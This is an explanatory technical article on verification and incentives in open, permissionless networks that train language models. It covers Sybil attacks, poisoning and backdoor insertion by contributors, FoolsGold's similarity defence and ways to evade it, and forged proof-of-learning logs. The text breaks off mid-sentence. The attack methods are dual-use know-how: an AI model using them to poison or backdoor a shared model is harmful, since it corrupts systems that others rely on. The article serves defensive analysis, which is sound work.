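# Verification, incentives and poisoning in permissionless training networks

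## How an open training network works and who can cheat it

A permissionless training network is a group of computers, connected over the internet, that train one AI model together. Anyone can join without approval or identification. The contributors who run the computers usually appear only as pseudonymous accounts, and the network pays them in cryptocurrency. Most large models are instead trained by one company that owns or rents a data centre full of matched chips. The company can trust those machines because its own staff or suppliers run them.

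Open networks are recent and still small. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) reported what was, to their knowledge, the first pre-training run of a language model with fully open participation. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in newly issued tokens. Covenant-72B followed in 2026 with 72 billion parameters, but Clark estimates in the AI newsletter *ImportAI 449* that it was trained on only about 160 chips at a time. Frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of thousands of chips.

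### One round of training

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss, which is the model's prediction error on a batch of data. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, so a training program can calculate which small change to the parameters will reduce the loss.

In a data centre, the machines exchange gradients after every step. Ordinary internet connections cannot carry that much traffic, so contributors to an open network take many steps alone and exchange only the result. A newcomer first downloads a recent copy of the shared model, which the others already have from the previous round. Each contributor then trains on its own share of the data for a fixed time, which was 20 minutes in the run that *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes. Finally, the contributor subtracts its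 newly trained parameters from the ones it started with. The difference is the pseudo-gradient, the change that the contributor proposes to the shared model.

The contributor compresses the pseudo-gradient and uploads it. Under Gauntlet, the scoring and payment scheme behind both Bittensor runs, each contributor uploads the file to its own cloud storage folder and posts the read key on the blockchain. Uploads count only if they arrive within a short window at the end of the round.

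Since other contributors can read these files, it matters who had what first. A hash helps to settle that. It is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing a single digit of the file changes the fingerprint beyond recognition. In Psyche, a training network built by the company Nous Research, machines announce a result by its hash and their peers then download the matching file, according to Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*. A contributor could also publish the hash before releasing the file. The hash then serves as a commitment: anyone can check afterwards that the released file is the one the contributor already had. (The fingerprint has to cover the contributor's account name too, or a copier could repost first the hash and then the file.)

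Participants called validators then score contributors' updates. A validator applies an update to a copy of the model and measures whether the loss on a small batch of data falls. The scores determine whose updates go into the shared model (in the 2025 run, only those of the fifteen top scorers) and how much each contributor is paid. The validator posts its scores on the blockchain, and the protocol credits each contributor's wallet with tokens, the network's own currency, according to those scores. Validators on Bittensor must also provide a stake, an amount of tokens that they can lose through dishonest or faulty scoring.

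Aggregation then combines the chosen pseudo-gradients into one update of the shared model. The basic rule is

new model = old model − learning rate × weighted sum of pseudo-gradients

or, in symbols, θ(new) = θ(old) − α (w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₙΔₙ). Here θ stands for the parameters, Δ for each contributor's pseudo-gradient and w for the weight it receives; a weight of zero leaves a contributor out. The learning rate α sets how far the model moves.

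Suppose the model had a single parameter with the value 2.00, and three contributors trained it to 1.90, 1.92 and 1.88. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10, 0.08 and 0.12. With equal weights of one third, the weighted sum is 0.10, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the parameter moves to 2.00 − 0.05 = 1.95. With a learning rate of 1, it would move to 1.90, the plain average of the three trained values. If the third contributor instead sends −6.18, the weighted sum becomes −2.00. With the learning rate of 0.5, the parameter then moves to 3.00, twenty times as far as before and in the wrong direction, even though the other two contributors are honest.

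Under Gauntlet, all contributors download the chosen files and compute the new model themselves, so no central server has to do this sum. Because they all apply the same rule, they arrive at the same parameters and can start the next round. In Covenant-72B the whole exchange took about 70 seconds. The process is still partly centralised, since in the 2025 run a single validator, the one with the most stake, supplied the list of whose updates to include.

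### Who may join

Many of these weaknesses matter little if the organisers choose the participants. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes such a whitelisted run, which trained a 10-billion-parameter model on machines from 30 compute providers on three continents, all connected through one private network. Besides companies, the providers included individuals thanked in the report only by their online handles, so a whitelist need not mean legal names. The run's fault handling dealt with crashes and departures. When four of twelve machines dropped out at once, the team went back to a saved copy of the model. Each machine sent a signal every two seconds, and the software removed any machine that stayed silent for six seconds, but a machine that kept signalling while it sent false updates would have passed this check.

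Psyche's first large run, a 40-billion-parameter model named Consilience, also had a whitelist, although a program on the Solana blockchain coordinated it. Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* promised to screen compute providers during the test phase and to open the network over time. The company had reason to be cautious because, by its own account, it did not yet have a practical way to verify contributors' work. For the runs after Consilience, Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* stresses that blockchain programs coordinate everything with no human intermediary. Those runs could still restrict who takes part, because a blockchain program can enforce a whitelist.

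*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-day run with 330 contributor machines and calls it permissionless. Anyone could apply, but a central service decided on each application. It could check that a machine was fast enough, ran an unmodified copy of the software and was reachable by its peers. It also required every machine to log in, so that the operators could bar an account for misbehaviour, and it issued short-lived credentials that it could refuse to renew. Pluralis Research, the company behind the run, kept the first and last parts of the model and all of the averaging on its own machines. The run was much more open than INTELLECT-1 but much less open than the Bittensor runs, where a contributor needs nobody's consent.

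Strangers were sharing computation for science long before open training networks existed. SETI@home used volunteers' home computers to search radio telescope recordings for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. It and other volunteer projects ran on a software platform called BOINC. *BOINC* (2019) describes the platform's simple defence against bad results. The server sends each job to two unrelated computers and accepts the answer if they agree; if not, it tries a third. Because this halves the useful capacity, BOINC relaxes the rule for computers with a good record. The longer a computer's unbroken run of confirmed results, the less often the server duplicates its jobs, and the chance of a check falls towards zero.

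Volunteers could also cheat to earn credit, a kind of score that the projects awarded for finished work. In a search for prime numbers, where the answer is nearly always "no", a cheater could return "no" every time without computing anything. BOINC counters this by requiring extra output that depends on the intermediate steps. *SETI@home* (2025) explains that the project's program similarly returned its best candidate signal of each type, even when none was strong enough to count, so that the project could check that the program had run properly.

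Relaxed checking of this kind is reasonable when the prize is a place on a leaderboard, because a volunteer with a long clean record has little to gain by abusing it. When every accepted job earns money, it can be worth building up a clean record in order to exploit it, and one person may find it worthwhile to run many accounts, which is known as a Sybil attack. A bad update also changes the model from which everyone starts the next round, while a wrong result in a telescope search spoils only one job, which the project can run again. Updates are harder to check, too. Two honest computers given the same BOINC job should agree within a known tolerance, but two honest contributors training on different data will send different updates, so there is no single right answer to compare them against.

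### Five kinds of bad contributor

The lazy contributor wants to be paid without bearing the considerable cost of training. Each participant in Covenant-72B, for example, was expected to provide at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Someone who trains for half the time, or on half the data, saves half the running cost, and someone who uploads plausible-looking noise saves nearly all of it. The defence has to detect missing computation, which is harder when a contributor does part of the work than when they do none, because an update from half the work still points in roughly the right direction.

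A copier does even less work, since it only has to download a file. Lidin and colleagues (2025) describe two forms of copying. A contributor can take a rival's update and repost it before the window closes, or one party can register several accounts and upload the same update from each. The copied update comes from real work and improves the model, so checking its quality does not expose the copying. The defence must instead establish whether the account that submitted the update did the computation. Comparing hashes catches only exact copies, because adding a little noise to the file changes its hash.

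Some contributors mean no harm. They do all the work but still send something useless because a chip is failing, a program has a bug or their copy of the model has fallen a few rounds behind. Lidin and colleagues note that some cause the fault themselves through good-faith attempts to raise their earnings. The defence must detect the defect itself, such as wrong dimensions, invalid numbers or an outdated starting point. Intent matters only for the penalty. Slashing, the confiscation of a participant's stake, would be a harsh penalty for a faulty memory chip, and a network that punishes accidents as fraud will drive away people it needs. When the aim is to keep the model safe, computer scientists often ignore intent and use the term Byzantine for any participant who may send anything at all, whether through malice or a fault.

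The saboteur wants training to fail. This might be a competitor, or a trader who has bet against the network's token. The attacker gives up pay and any deposit, but sabotage need not take much computation. As in the single-parameter example, one outsized update can be enough. Lidin and colleagues (2025) concede that a pseudo-gradient of excessive magnitude could disrupt the aggregation if it got in even once. A lazy contributor caught after ten rounds has stolen ten rounds' pay, a loss the network can tolerate. Sabotage has to be caught before the updates are averaged, or the averaging has to limit what any single update can do. A patient saboteur will avoid outsized updates and send small errors that all push the model in the same direction.

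The last kind of attacker wants the model to work well but also to contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. This attacker may do all the honest work as well as the extra work of planting the backdoor, so this method takes the most computation of the five ways to cheat. But the network pays for the honest work, so a scheme that rewards useful updates does not deter this attacker and may even fund the attack. Defenders must find a behaviour that never appears in ordinary use of the model.

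### Three different tests

Because of these differences, no single check can protect an open network. It needs to check whether work was done, whether it helped and whether it was harmless, since an update can pass any one of these checks and fail another.

To check that work was done, someone compares the update with the computation the contributor was supposed to perform. Nous Research has tried this by giving the same work to more than one machine and checking whether the results fall within an expected range. A range that is too narrow rejects honest work, because arithmetic differs slightly between machines, while one that is too wide lets an attacker steer the training a little at a time. Lidin and colleagues (2025) want contributors to compete by using more data or better settings rather than do identical work, and a strict comparison would reject someone who had trained on twice the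 required data.

A validator can avoid this problem by checking whether an update helped, which requires only the loss before and after. Because this check ignores how the contributor produced the update, a stolen update scores as well as an original one. Honest work can also fail the check. In the Gauntlet simulations, the measured improvement varied a great deal from step to step even when the same contributor used the same method, so one poor score is weak evidence about a contributor.

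Harmlessness is the hardest of the three to check. A validator measures loss on a sample of ordinary text, so a backdoor triggered by an odd string of words that the sample does not contain has no effect on the score. The update may well lower the loss, since most of it is honest training. Recomputing the work offers only partial protection, because if the attacker has poisoned the training data, a second machine that repeats the computation on the same data will get the same result and confirm it. A validator knows what to measure for the first two tests, but to test for a backdoor directly it would need some idea of the trigger, which only the attacker has.

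## Fake identities and the loss of the honest majority

All three tests check one update at a time. Other defences compare contributors with one another, for example by duplicating jobs, as BOINC does, or by replacing the average of the updates with a median. These methods need an honest majority, meaning that more than half of the participants follow the protocol. But an open network has a list of accounts, not of people, so one attacker can create a false majority by opening many accounts, which is called a Sybil attack.

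Lidin and colleagues found at least 70 distinct contributor IDs in the blockchain records of Covenant-72B's training. They call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because an ID can change owners. But it is a lower bound only if nobody ran several IDs at once, which the count cannot rule out.

### Why nobody can count the participants

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), argued that without a trusted authority to certify identities, one party can always pose as many, except under assumptions that no large network can meet. His model favors the defender by assuming that every message arrives, nobody can flood the network, and cryptography works. The owner of an account can therefore use a secret key to prove that it is the same account as yesterday, but cannot prove that they have no other accounts, because anyone can generate a second key.

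Without a central authority, a participant can test whether accounts belong to different parties only by setting each account a task that one party could not perform for two accounts at once. Douceur considers tasks that rely on three limited resources. To test communication, the challenger accepts only replies that arrive within a short interval. To test storage, it sends each account a large file of random data and later asks for excerpts. To test computation, it sends a random number y and asks for two values, x and z, such that the hash of all three joined together ends in a given number of zero bits. The account can find these values only by trial and error, so each extra zero bit doubles the effort, but checking the answer takes a single calculation.

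Such tests can at best measure a party's resources, so a party with 100 times the resources of the weakest contributor that the network wants to admit can pass as 100 contributors. The tests must also run simultaneously. Otherwise, a party can reuse the same machines to pass the test for one account after another, without limit.

Letting accepted accounts vouch for newcomers does not help. If approval from ten accounts is enough, a group that can obtain ten accounts can admit as many more as it likes. A single ordinary machine can also gain several accounts if newcomers are tested at different times. For example, if 100 honest participants do the testing and ten approvals are enough, the machine can present a different account to each group of ten and end up with ten accounts. A network that could survive a third of its accounts being bad would then survive only a thirtieth of its participants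 being bad.

Douceur concluded that a network without an identity authority could prevent fake identities only if all participants had nearly equal resources, everyone tested every account at the same time, and more participants had to vouch for an account than there were bad participants. He thought these conditions unrealistic at large scale.

Training rounds partly provide simultaneous testing. Contributors to Covenant-72B all had to train at the same time, and again in the next round, so a machine could not earn a place for one account and then move on to another. But nothing makes contributors' resources equal, and a developer of frontier models has more than a hundred times as many chips as the whole network used.

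### What an account costs

Designers of open networks therefore charge for each account, most simply through a registration fee. The fee stops someone from opening ten thousand accounts for free, but a rich attacker can pay it, and a fee high enough to deter that attacker would also keep out honest newcomers.

A stake, by contrast, remains the owner's property, so unless the network confiscates it, holding it costs only what the money could have earned elsewhere. If influence is proportional to stake, splitting a stake across accounts gives no advantage, because 1,000 tokens carry the same weight in one account as in ten. But a party that can buy most of the tokens can gain a majority without fake accounts.

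A network can also limit how many updates it accepts in each round. In Covenant-72B, an average of 24.4 contributors submitted updates each round, but no more than 20 updates could enter the shared model. An attacker therefore had to outrank honest contributors, not just join them. But the cap also fixes the number of accounts an attacker needs. If 11 of the attacker's accounts rank high enough to be selected, they form a majority of the 20, however many honest contributors submit updates.

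Proof of hardware ties an account to a physical chip, usually through a secret key that the manufacturer builds in. A thousand accounts then need a thousand chips. Douceur points out that schemes of this kind implicitly bring back an identity authority, because everyone has to trust whoever issues the keys. The key also identifies the chip, not its user, so someone who rents a thousand chips still gets a thousand accounts.

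Finally, a network can require useful work, as Gauntlet does. This work is expensive to fake, and requiring it adds no burden for honest contributors, who came to do it anyway. However, an attacker earns back at least part of the rent for training hardware in tokens, which would not happen with a fee.

### When splitting pays

How pay rises with output determines whether a contributor gains by splitting its machines among several accounts. For example, a contributor might have ten GPUs, the chips used for training, each producing one unit of output.

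| Pay for each account | One account with ten GPUs | Ten accounts with one GPU each | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to output (linear) | 10 | 10 | No difference |
| Square root of output (concave) | 3.2 | 10 | Split |
| Square of output (convex) | 100 | 10 | Merge |

Gauntlet subtracts the lowest score in the network from each contributor's score, squares the result and pays contributors in proportion to it. Lidin and colleagues chose this rule to discourage contributors from splitting their GPUs across several identities. They would rather see ten GPUs produce one excellent update than ten ordinary ones.

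The effect can be large. Suppose a one-GPU account scores 1 point above the minimum, a ten-GPU account scores 10, and the rest of the network consists of 90 one-GPU accounts. If the owner of the ten GPUs runs them as ten accounts, it receives 10 of 100 shares, or 10 per cent of the pay. If it runs them as one account, it receives 100 of 190 shares, or 53 per cent, while supplying a tenth of the network's computation. The rule thus discourages fake accounts by favouring big contributors over small ones.

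This calculation assumes that ten times the computation produces ten times the score, which may well be wrong. If the score grows only with the square root of computation, the ten-GPU account scores 3.16, its square is 10, and merging and splitting earn the same. If the score grows more slowly, for example with computation to the power 0.3, the merged account scores about 2 and earns about 4 shares, while ten separate accounts earn 10 in total. Lidin and colleagues observed that contributors who processed more data achieved better loss scores, but this does not establish how fast the final score rises with computation. The final score also depends on how contributors rank against each other, not simply on how much better one did than another.

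A saboteur cares more about influence than pay, and the 2025 run allocated the two differently. Each of the fifteen top scorers had the same weight in the average, so one account with ten GPUs could have at most one fifteenth of the total weight. Ten accounts with one GPU each would have had two thirds if they all reached the top fifteen. The rules therefore encourage a saboteur to split GPUs across several accounts, although they encourage an honest contributor to combine them in one.

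### The price of a majority

Covenant-72B gives enough detail to roughly estimate the cost of renting hardware for a majority. Every contributor selected for a round had equal weight, so 11 accounts make up a majority of a full round. Each contributor was expected to have at least eight B200 chips, so 11 accounts would need at least 88. At an assumed $4 per chip per hour, renting 88 chips would cost $352 an hour, or about $8,400 a day. Each $1 change in the hourly price per chip would change the daily cost by about $2,100.

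Holding the majority for the whole run would cost the attacker more, about $685,000 in rent at the same assumed price. A company or a government could afford this far more easily than a vandal could. The estimate is based on a run of about 5,500 rounds, or 81 days, calculated from the batch size, the average of 16.9 contributors and the total of 1.1 trillion tokens (the word fragments that make up the training text).

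These figures assume that every fake account does good work until the validator selects it. An average round had 16.9 contributors, which left about three places free, so the other eight fake accounts would each have had to displace an honest contributor. The attacker would earn tokens for this good work, and if the tokens covered the rent, the majority would cost nothing until the attack began. Once it began, the 11 accounts would also control the median that Covenant-72B used to scale the size of each contribution.

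An attacker needs fewer machines if one machine can serve several accounts. Douceur noticed that a party can combine several of his hash puzzles and solve them as one. The challenger can detect this by comparing the solutions, because they contain the same string. Training results can't be compared this exactly, so someone could train once on the data meant for two accounts, add a little noise and submit the result twice. Gauntlet gives each account its own data to make this harder, but the less reliably it detects shared work, the fewer machines an attacker needs for a majority.

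### Assigning contributors at random

Some networks divide the model among contributors because it is too big for one contributor's machine. Each group of consecutive layers forms a stage, several contributors hold copies of each stage, and the data pass through the stages in turn. An attacker needs a majority in only one stage to defeat a check that compares the contributors there. Assigning contributors to stages at random makes it harder to concentrate fake accounts in one stage.

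Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, work out how much protection this offers. Suppose that there are p stages with d contributors each. Every stage has an honest majority with a probability of at least 1 − ε if the total number b of malicious contributors satisfies

b ≤ dp/2 − p √((d/2) ln(p/ε))

The first term is half of the network. The second is a safety margin, needed because random assignment will put more attackers in some stages than in others. For a given number of contributors per stage, the margin is a larger fraction of the network when there are more stages, because any stage could fail, or when the designer accepts less risk.

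With 16 stages, 100 contributors in each and a 5 per cent risk, the formula allows about 528 malicious contributors out of 1,600, or 33 per cent. With 1,000 in each stage, it allows about 45 per cent. With eight in each stage, the result is negative, so the formula gives no guarantee against even one attacker. For 16 stages at this risk level, the formula allows attackers only if each stage has at least 12 contributors.

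Dolatabadi and colleagues tested their detector mostly with 16 stages of eight contributors. They placed a fixed number of attackers in each stage, usually two or three, so chance could not put too many in one stage. Their formula is conservative, and counting the possible assignments directly gives a better estimate of the risk. With 12 attackers among the 128 contributors, the chance that any stage lacks an honest majority is just under 5 per cent. With 32 attackers, a quarter of the network, it is over 80 per cent.

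Random assignment also doesn't limit the number of fake accounts. If accounts are easy to create, an attacker who dislikes an assignment can abandon the account and open another, repeating this until enough of the attacker's accounts land in the same stage.

### Looking for accounts that act alike

Accounts with the same owner may be detectable because they push the model in the same direction. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, tested this idea in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model on private data and send only their updates to a central server. They first showed that an attack may need very few fake accounts. Ten honest participants each held images of one handwritten digit, and the attacker's accounts held images of the digit 1 labelled as 7. The final model misclassified 35.9 per cent of the 1s as 7s with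 one attacking account and 96.2 per cent with two.

The two fake accounts were far from a majority of the twelve, but they outweighed the only honest participant who had any images of the digit 1. An attacker who wants to change one particular behaviour has to outweigh only the contributors whose data are relevant to that behaviour.

Their defence, FoolsGold, adds up each account's updates over time and compares the direction of every pair of totals. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. The weight of an account is roughly

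weight = 1 − highest similarity to any other account

If two fake accounts have a similarity of 0.95, each receives a weight of 0.05, while an honest participant whose closest match is 0.20 receives 0.80. FoolsGold then rescales the weights so that the highest becomes 1, and reduces very low ones to zero. Without the last step, hundreds of small weights can add up. In a test with 990 fake accounts and ten honest participants, FoolsGold stopped the attack with this step but failed without it.

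FoolsGold performed worst against a single attacker, who has no accomplices to resemble. In one such test, on records of computer network traffic, it misclassified an honest participant as an accomplice and reduced that participant's weight.

Language models pose a more serious difficulty because honest contributors, who train the same model on random samples of the same text, also resemble each other. Fung and colleagues tested participants with similar data, using images of digits and faces, and the attack still changed the classification of fewer than 1 per cent of the target images. However, most of their tests compared only the latest updates. Adding updates over many rounds makes honest contributors look more alike, because the shared part accumulates while the random differences partly cancel. Suppose each update has a shared part, which always points the same way, and a random part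 three times as long. Two honest contributors then have a similarity of 0.1 in a single round but about 0.92 after 100 rounds. A lone saboteur whose updates resembled nobody else's could then receive the highest weight.

Another objection, raised in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023), is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of participants, and that the server needs enough memory to hold all their models. Twenty accounts make 190 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500. The number of pairs is hardly an obstacle for a network the size of Covenant-72B.

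Fake accounts can also hide how similar their updates are. Two accounts can start with the same harmful update, then one adds random noise and the other subtracts the same noise. The two updates point in different directions, but the noise cancels when the server adds them. This attack succeeded when FoolsGold compared all of the model's parameters, but failed when it compared only the most influential ones, fewer than 10 per cent of the total. At 1 per cent, however, honest participants' updates also began to look coordinated.

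A more patient attacker can calculate how similar its accounts look, send harmful updates only while the similarity is below a chosen limit, and send noise the rest of the time. With a very strict limit, this took at least ten fake accounts for each honest participant who opposed the attack. Fung and colleagues concede that an informed attacker with enough accounts can get past FoolsGold, but they expect the right limit to be hard to find because it depends on the number of honest participants and on their data. The attacker in their setting cannot see honest participants' individual updates, whereas under Gauntlet every contributor can download them, so an attacker could measure how similar the honest accounts are and make its own accounts equally similar.

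## Checking work by doing it again

A network can also check a contributor directly by repeating its work. Someone starts from the same parameters, trains on the same data in the same order and compares the result with what the contributor submitted. An attacker can't change the correct result by owning more accounts. But a complete repeat takes as much computation as the original training, and two machines rarely produce exactly the same numbers, even when nobody cheats.

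### Proof-of-learning

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) tried to reduce the computation needed to check training by repeating it. The trainer keeps a log, which a verifier uses to repeat only selected parts of the training. Jia and colleagues intended the method for proving who trained a stolen model and for checking untrusted machines in distributed training.

Every k steps, the trainer saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's parameters. It also records which training examples it used at each step, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. It then encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp, so nobody else can copy the log or claim to have published it first.

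The verifier works through the log as follows:

1. It checks the starting parameters. If the trainer claims to have started from random values, a statistical test shows whether they look random. If the trainer started from an existing model, that model needs a log of its own.
2. For each epoch (one pass through the training data), it measures how far the parameters moved between neighbouring checkpoints and selects the segments with the largest movements.
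3. It loads the checkpoint at the start of a selected segment, compares the data with the recorded hashes and trains for k steps with the recorded settings.
4. It accepts the segment if the distance between its own result and the trainer's next checkpoint is no more than a tolerance, δ.

Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest weight changes because honest updates are usually small, whereas a forger who skips part of the training has to make a large change somewhere to make up for the missing steps. Their test runs trained small image classifiers for 200 epochs of 390 steps each. With a checkpoint every 100 steps and one check per epoch, a verifier would repeat about a quarter of the training.

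The tolerance allows for small differences between machines, and these accumulate quickly. Jia and colleagues expressed the error on a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated single steps of the smaller classifier's training, the error was at most about 0.001. When they repeated the whole run, with the same starting parameters and the same data in the same order, it was about 0.96. The software's built-in settings for reproducible arithmetic reduced this to about 0.57, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. A verifier therefore has to check short segments, each starting from a fresh checkpoint.

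### Forging the log

Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from a finished model to a plausible training history would take at least as much computation as training. But a forger needs only a list of checkpoints in which every segment falls within the tolerance, not a real history.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, constructed such lists. Their forger has a copy of the finished model and draws random starting values from the expected distribution. It puts the largest value where the finished model has its largest parameter, and so on down to the smallest. The starting point then passes the statistical test but lies unusually close to the finished model. The forger spaces checkpoints evenly between this starting point and the finished model, with neighbours less than δ apart. Finally, it alters the training images, too slightly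 for a person to notice, until training on them hardly moves the model. A verifier that trains on these images ends up almost where it started, which is within δ of the next checkpoint.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, forged histories of 1,000 to 4,000 steps passed the check and took less time to produce than the honest run of 78,000 steps. On the harder CIFAR-100, the range was only 1,300 to 1,700 steps, but a faster version of the attack widened it to 1,500–4,000.

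All seven inventors of proof-of-learning then helped develop another attack on it. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) first pointed out that the forgery by Zhang and colleagues depends on a wide tolerance, which the verifier can refuse. When they reduced the checkpoint interval and the tolerance for CIFAR-100 by a factor of ten, the attack stopped working. Their own forgery is simpler and takes much less computation. The forger leaves the images unchanged and declares a learning rate of almost zero.

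Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0 and finishes at 1, and δ is 0.01. The forger writes down 201 checkpoints, each 0.005 above the last. To check the segment from 0.500 to 0.505, the verifier trains from 0.500 with the declared learning rate, which barely changes the parameter. The result is still about 0.005 from the forger's checkpoint, which is less than δ, so the segment passes. Every other segment passes for the same reason, though the forger has not trained at all. In the experiments, this attack passed even when the verifier recomputed every update. A smaller δ only forces the forger to write down more checkpoints, which takes almost no work, and if δ is too small, the verifier starts rejecting honest work.

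Fang and colleagues also exploited the rule of checking only the largest updates. Their forger did just enough real training, at a high learning rate, to produce the five largest updates in each epoch, and made up the rest. A verifier who checked those five found nothing wrong.

They suggest a tolerance that shrinks with the update:

δ = α × the smaller of ‖g‖ and ‖g′‖

Here g is the update in the log, g′ is the verifier's own version of it, and ‖ ‖ means length. In the one-parameter example, g′ is almost zero, so the tolerance is too, and the forged segment fails. With α = 1, this rule stopped every attack known at the time. But it is still loose for a network at risk of sabotage, because an update can pass while pointing almost 60 degrees away from the honest direction. Fang and colleagues could not prove that any tolerance would be safe, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024)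 lists a proof-of-learning that withstands attack as an unsolved problem.

An open network could block the published forgeries more easily than a court settling a dispute over a stolen model. It can prescribe the learning rate and assign the data, the second of which Zhang and colleagues say would make their attack easy to detect. It would still have to tolerate some error, and a saboteur could use that margin in every round. The verifier also has to obtain the checkpoints. At four bytes per parameter, one checkpoint of a model the size of Covenant-72B takes 288 gigabytes. Adam, a common training algorithm, stores two more numbers for each parameter, which brings the total to 864 gigabytes.

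### Why honest machines disagree

Honest machines can produce different results because a computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. The tolerance therefore has to be above zero, which leaves a margin to exploit.

A machine that keeps three significant digits can get different results when it adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004, depending on the order. If it adds from left to right, the first sum is 1.004, which it rounds to 1.00, and the second addition again gives 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and then 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01.

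A GPU splits each large calculation among thousands of parallel threads. GPU models differ in their number of processing units and amount of fast memory, so they divide the work differently and add the pieces in a different order, which can change how the result is rounded. The discrepancy in one training step is tiny, but the next step starts from slightly different parameters, and over thousands of steps the two trained models diverge.

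Calculating with extra digits and rounding at the end removes most of the discrepancies but not all. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, give the example of adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in 32-bit arithmetic and then rounding to 16 bits. The sum lies almost exactly halfway between the neighbouring 16-bit numbers 23.375 and 23.390625. It rounds to the higher one when the three numbers are added in the order given, and to the lower one when the last two are swapped.

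In their solution, the trainer records which way it rounds. It calculates in 64-bit arithmetic, rounds to 32 bits after each intermediate operation and logs the decisions that another machine might make differently, so that the verifier can copy them. An example with whole numbers shows why the trainer should not log every decision. If the trainer gets 2.501 and the verifier gets 2.499, the verifier must copy the decision to round up, or it will get 2 instead of 3. But if the trainer gets 2.999 and the verifier gets 3.001, both would round to 3 on their own, and copying the decision to round up would give the verifier 4. The trainer therefore logs a decision only when the value is far enough from the number it rounds to.

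Srivastava and colleagues used this method to obtain identical parameters on three different models of Nvidia GPU, both for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and for GPT-2, an early language model with 117 million.

The other solution is to make every machine add in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) does this with a software library called RepOps. Most of the researchers work at Gensyn, a company building a market for machine learning computation. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum of many terms. RepOps adds the terms within each entry one after another in a fixed order, but a GPU can still calculate different entries in parallel because they do not affect one another.

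This leaves some of the GPU's capacity idle. For large matrices, multiplication took about 35 per cent longer on one GPU and 60 to 70 per cent longer on another. The slowdown for complete models varied much more:

| Model and task | GPU | Extra time with RepOps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, training | A100 (40 GB) | 67% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, training | T4 (16 GB) | 374% |
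| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters, training | A100 (40 GB) | 312% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters, training | T4 (16 GB) | 258% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning | A100 (80 GB) | 126% |

Rounding logs seem to have a lower time overhead. Arun and colleagues put it at 20 to 40 per cent for GPT-2, but that figure comes from a different model and different hardware from those in their own tests. They also report that the logs take up 18 megabytes per training step, so 1,000 steps would produce 18 gigabytes for the verifier to download. They object, too, that the errors are not guaranteed to stay within the extra digits. If they didn't, copying the trainer's decisions would no longer make the two machines' results match.

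The published version of RepOps works only in 32-bit arithmetic and on a single GPU, so it would not suit a run like Covenant-72B, where each contributor needed several GPUs. Arun and colleagues could not fully train the 8-billion-parameter model in 32-bit arithmetic because it did not fit in their GPUs' memory. They expect the same principle to work across several GPUs, but the GPUs would also have to combine their partial results in a fixed order.

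### Settling a dispute with a weak referee

Once honest results match to the last digit, a network can compare hashes instead of models. Arun and colleagues build on an older idea called refereed delegation, in which two contributors do the same job independently and each sends a hash of its result. If the hashes match, the network accepts the result. If they differ, at least one contributor is wrong, and a referee has to find out which. The referee recomputes only one small piece of the job, so it could be a laptop rather than the powerful machine a verifier would otherwise need.

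Both contributors began with the same model, so if they finished with different ones, there must be a step that both started with the same parameters and ended with different ones. In the original form of refereed delegation, the referee finds this step by bisection, repeatedly halving the disputed stretch.

Suppose two contributors run the same 1,024-step job and one cheats at step 700. The referee first asks both for a hash of their parameters after step 512. The hashes match, so the dispute lies in the second half. The hashes after step 768 differ, so it lies between steps 512 and 768. The remaining comparisons fall at steps 640, 704, 672, 688, 696, 700, 698 and 699. These ten rounds show that the parameters matched after step 699 and differed after step 700. Ten rounds are always enough for 1,024 steps, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves 1. A job with a million steps would need 20.

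The contributors commit to their hashes as they go, so neither contributor can change its hashes after learning which part the referee is checking. If a contributor refuses to answer within a set time, the referee can rule against it, as Srivastava and colleagues propose for their version of bisection.

Verde replaces the halving with fewer, larger exchanges, because hashing the model after every step is slow. For Llama with 8 billion parameters, one hash of the parameters and the training algorithm's stored values took about 15 seconds. In the 1,024-step job, the contributors could save a checkpoint and its hash after every 32nd step. The referee would compare the two lists of 32 hashes and find that they match up to step 672 but not at step 704. Both contributors would then repeat the 32 steps in between, about 3 per cent of the job, and hash after each one. A second comparison would show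 that the hashes first differ at step 700. Saving more checkpoints reduces the repeated work but takes more storage. Arun and colleagues estimate that 20 checkpoints of the 8-billion-parameter model would take a few hundred gigabytes, and 100 a few terabytes.

The referee still cannot recompute step 700, because a single training step of a large model needs more memory than a laptop has. But each step consists of many smaller operations, such as matrix multiplications, in an order that everyone knows in advance. The contributors send a hash for every operation in the disputed step, covering its inputs, its outputs and its place in the sequence. These hashes must combine into the hash that the contributor has already given for the whole step, so it cannot invent a new version of events at this stage. The referee then looks for the first operation on which the two lists differ. There are three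 possibilities:

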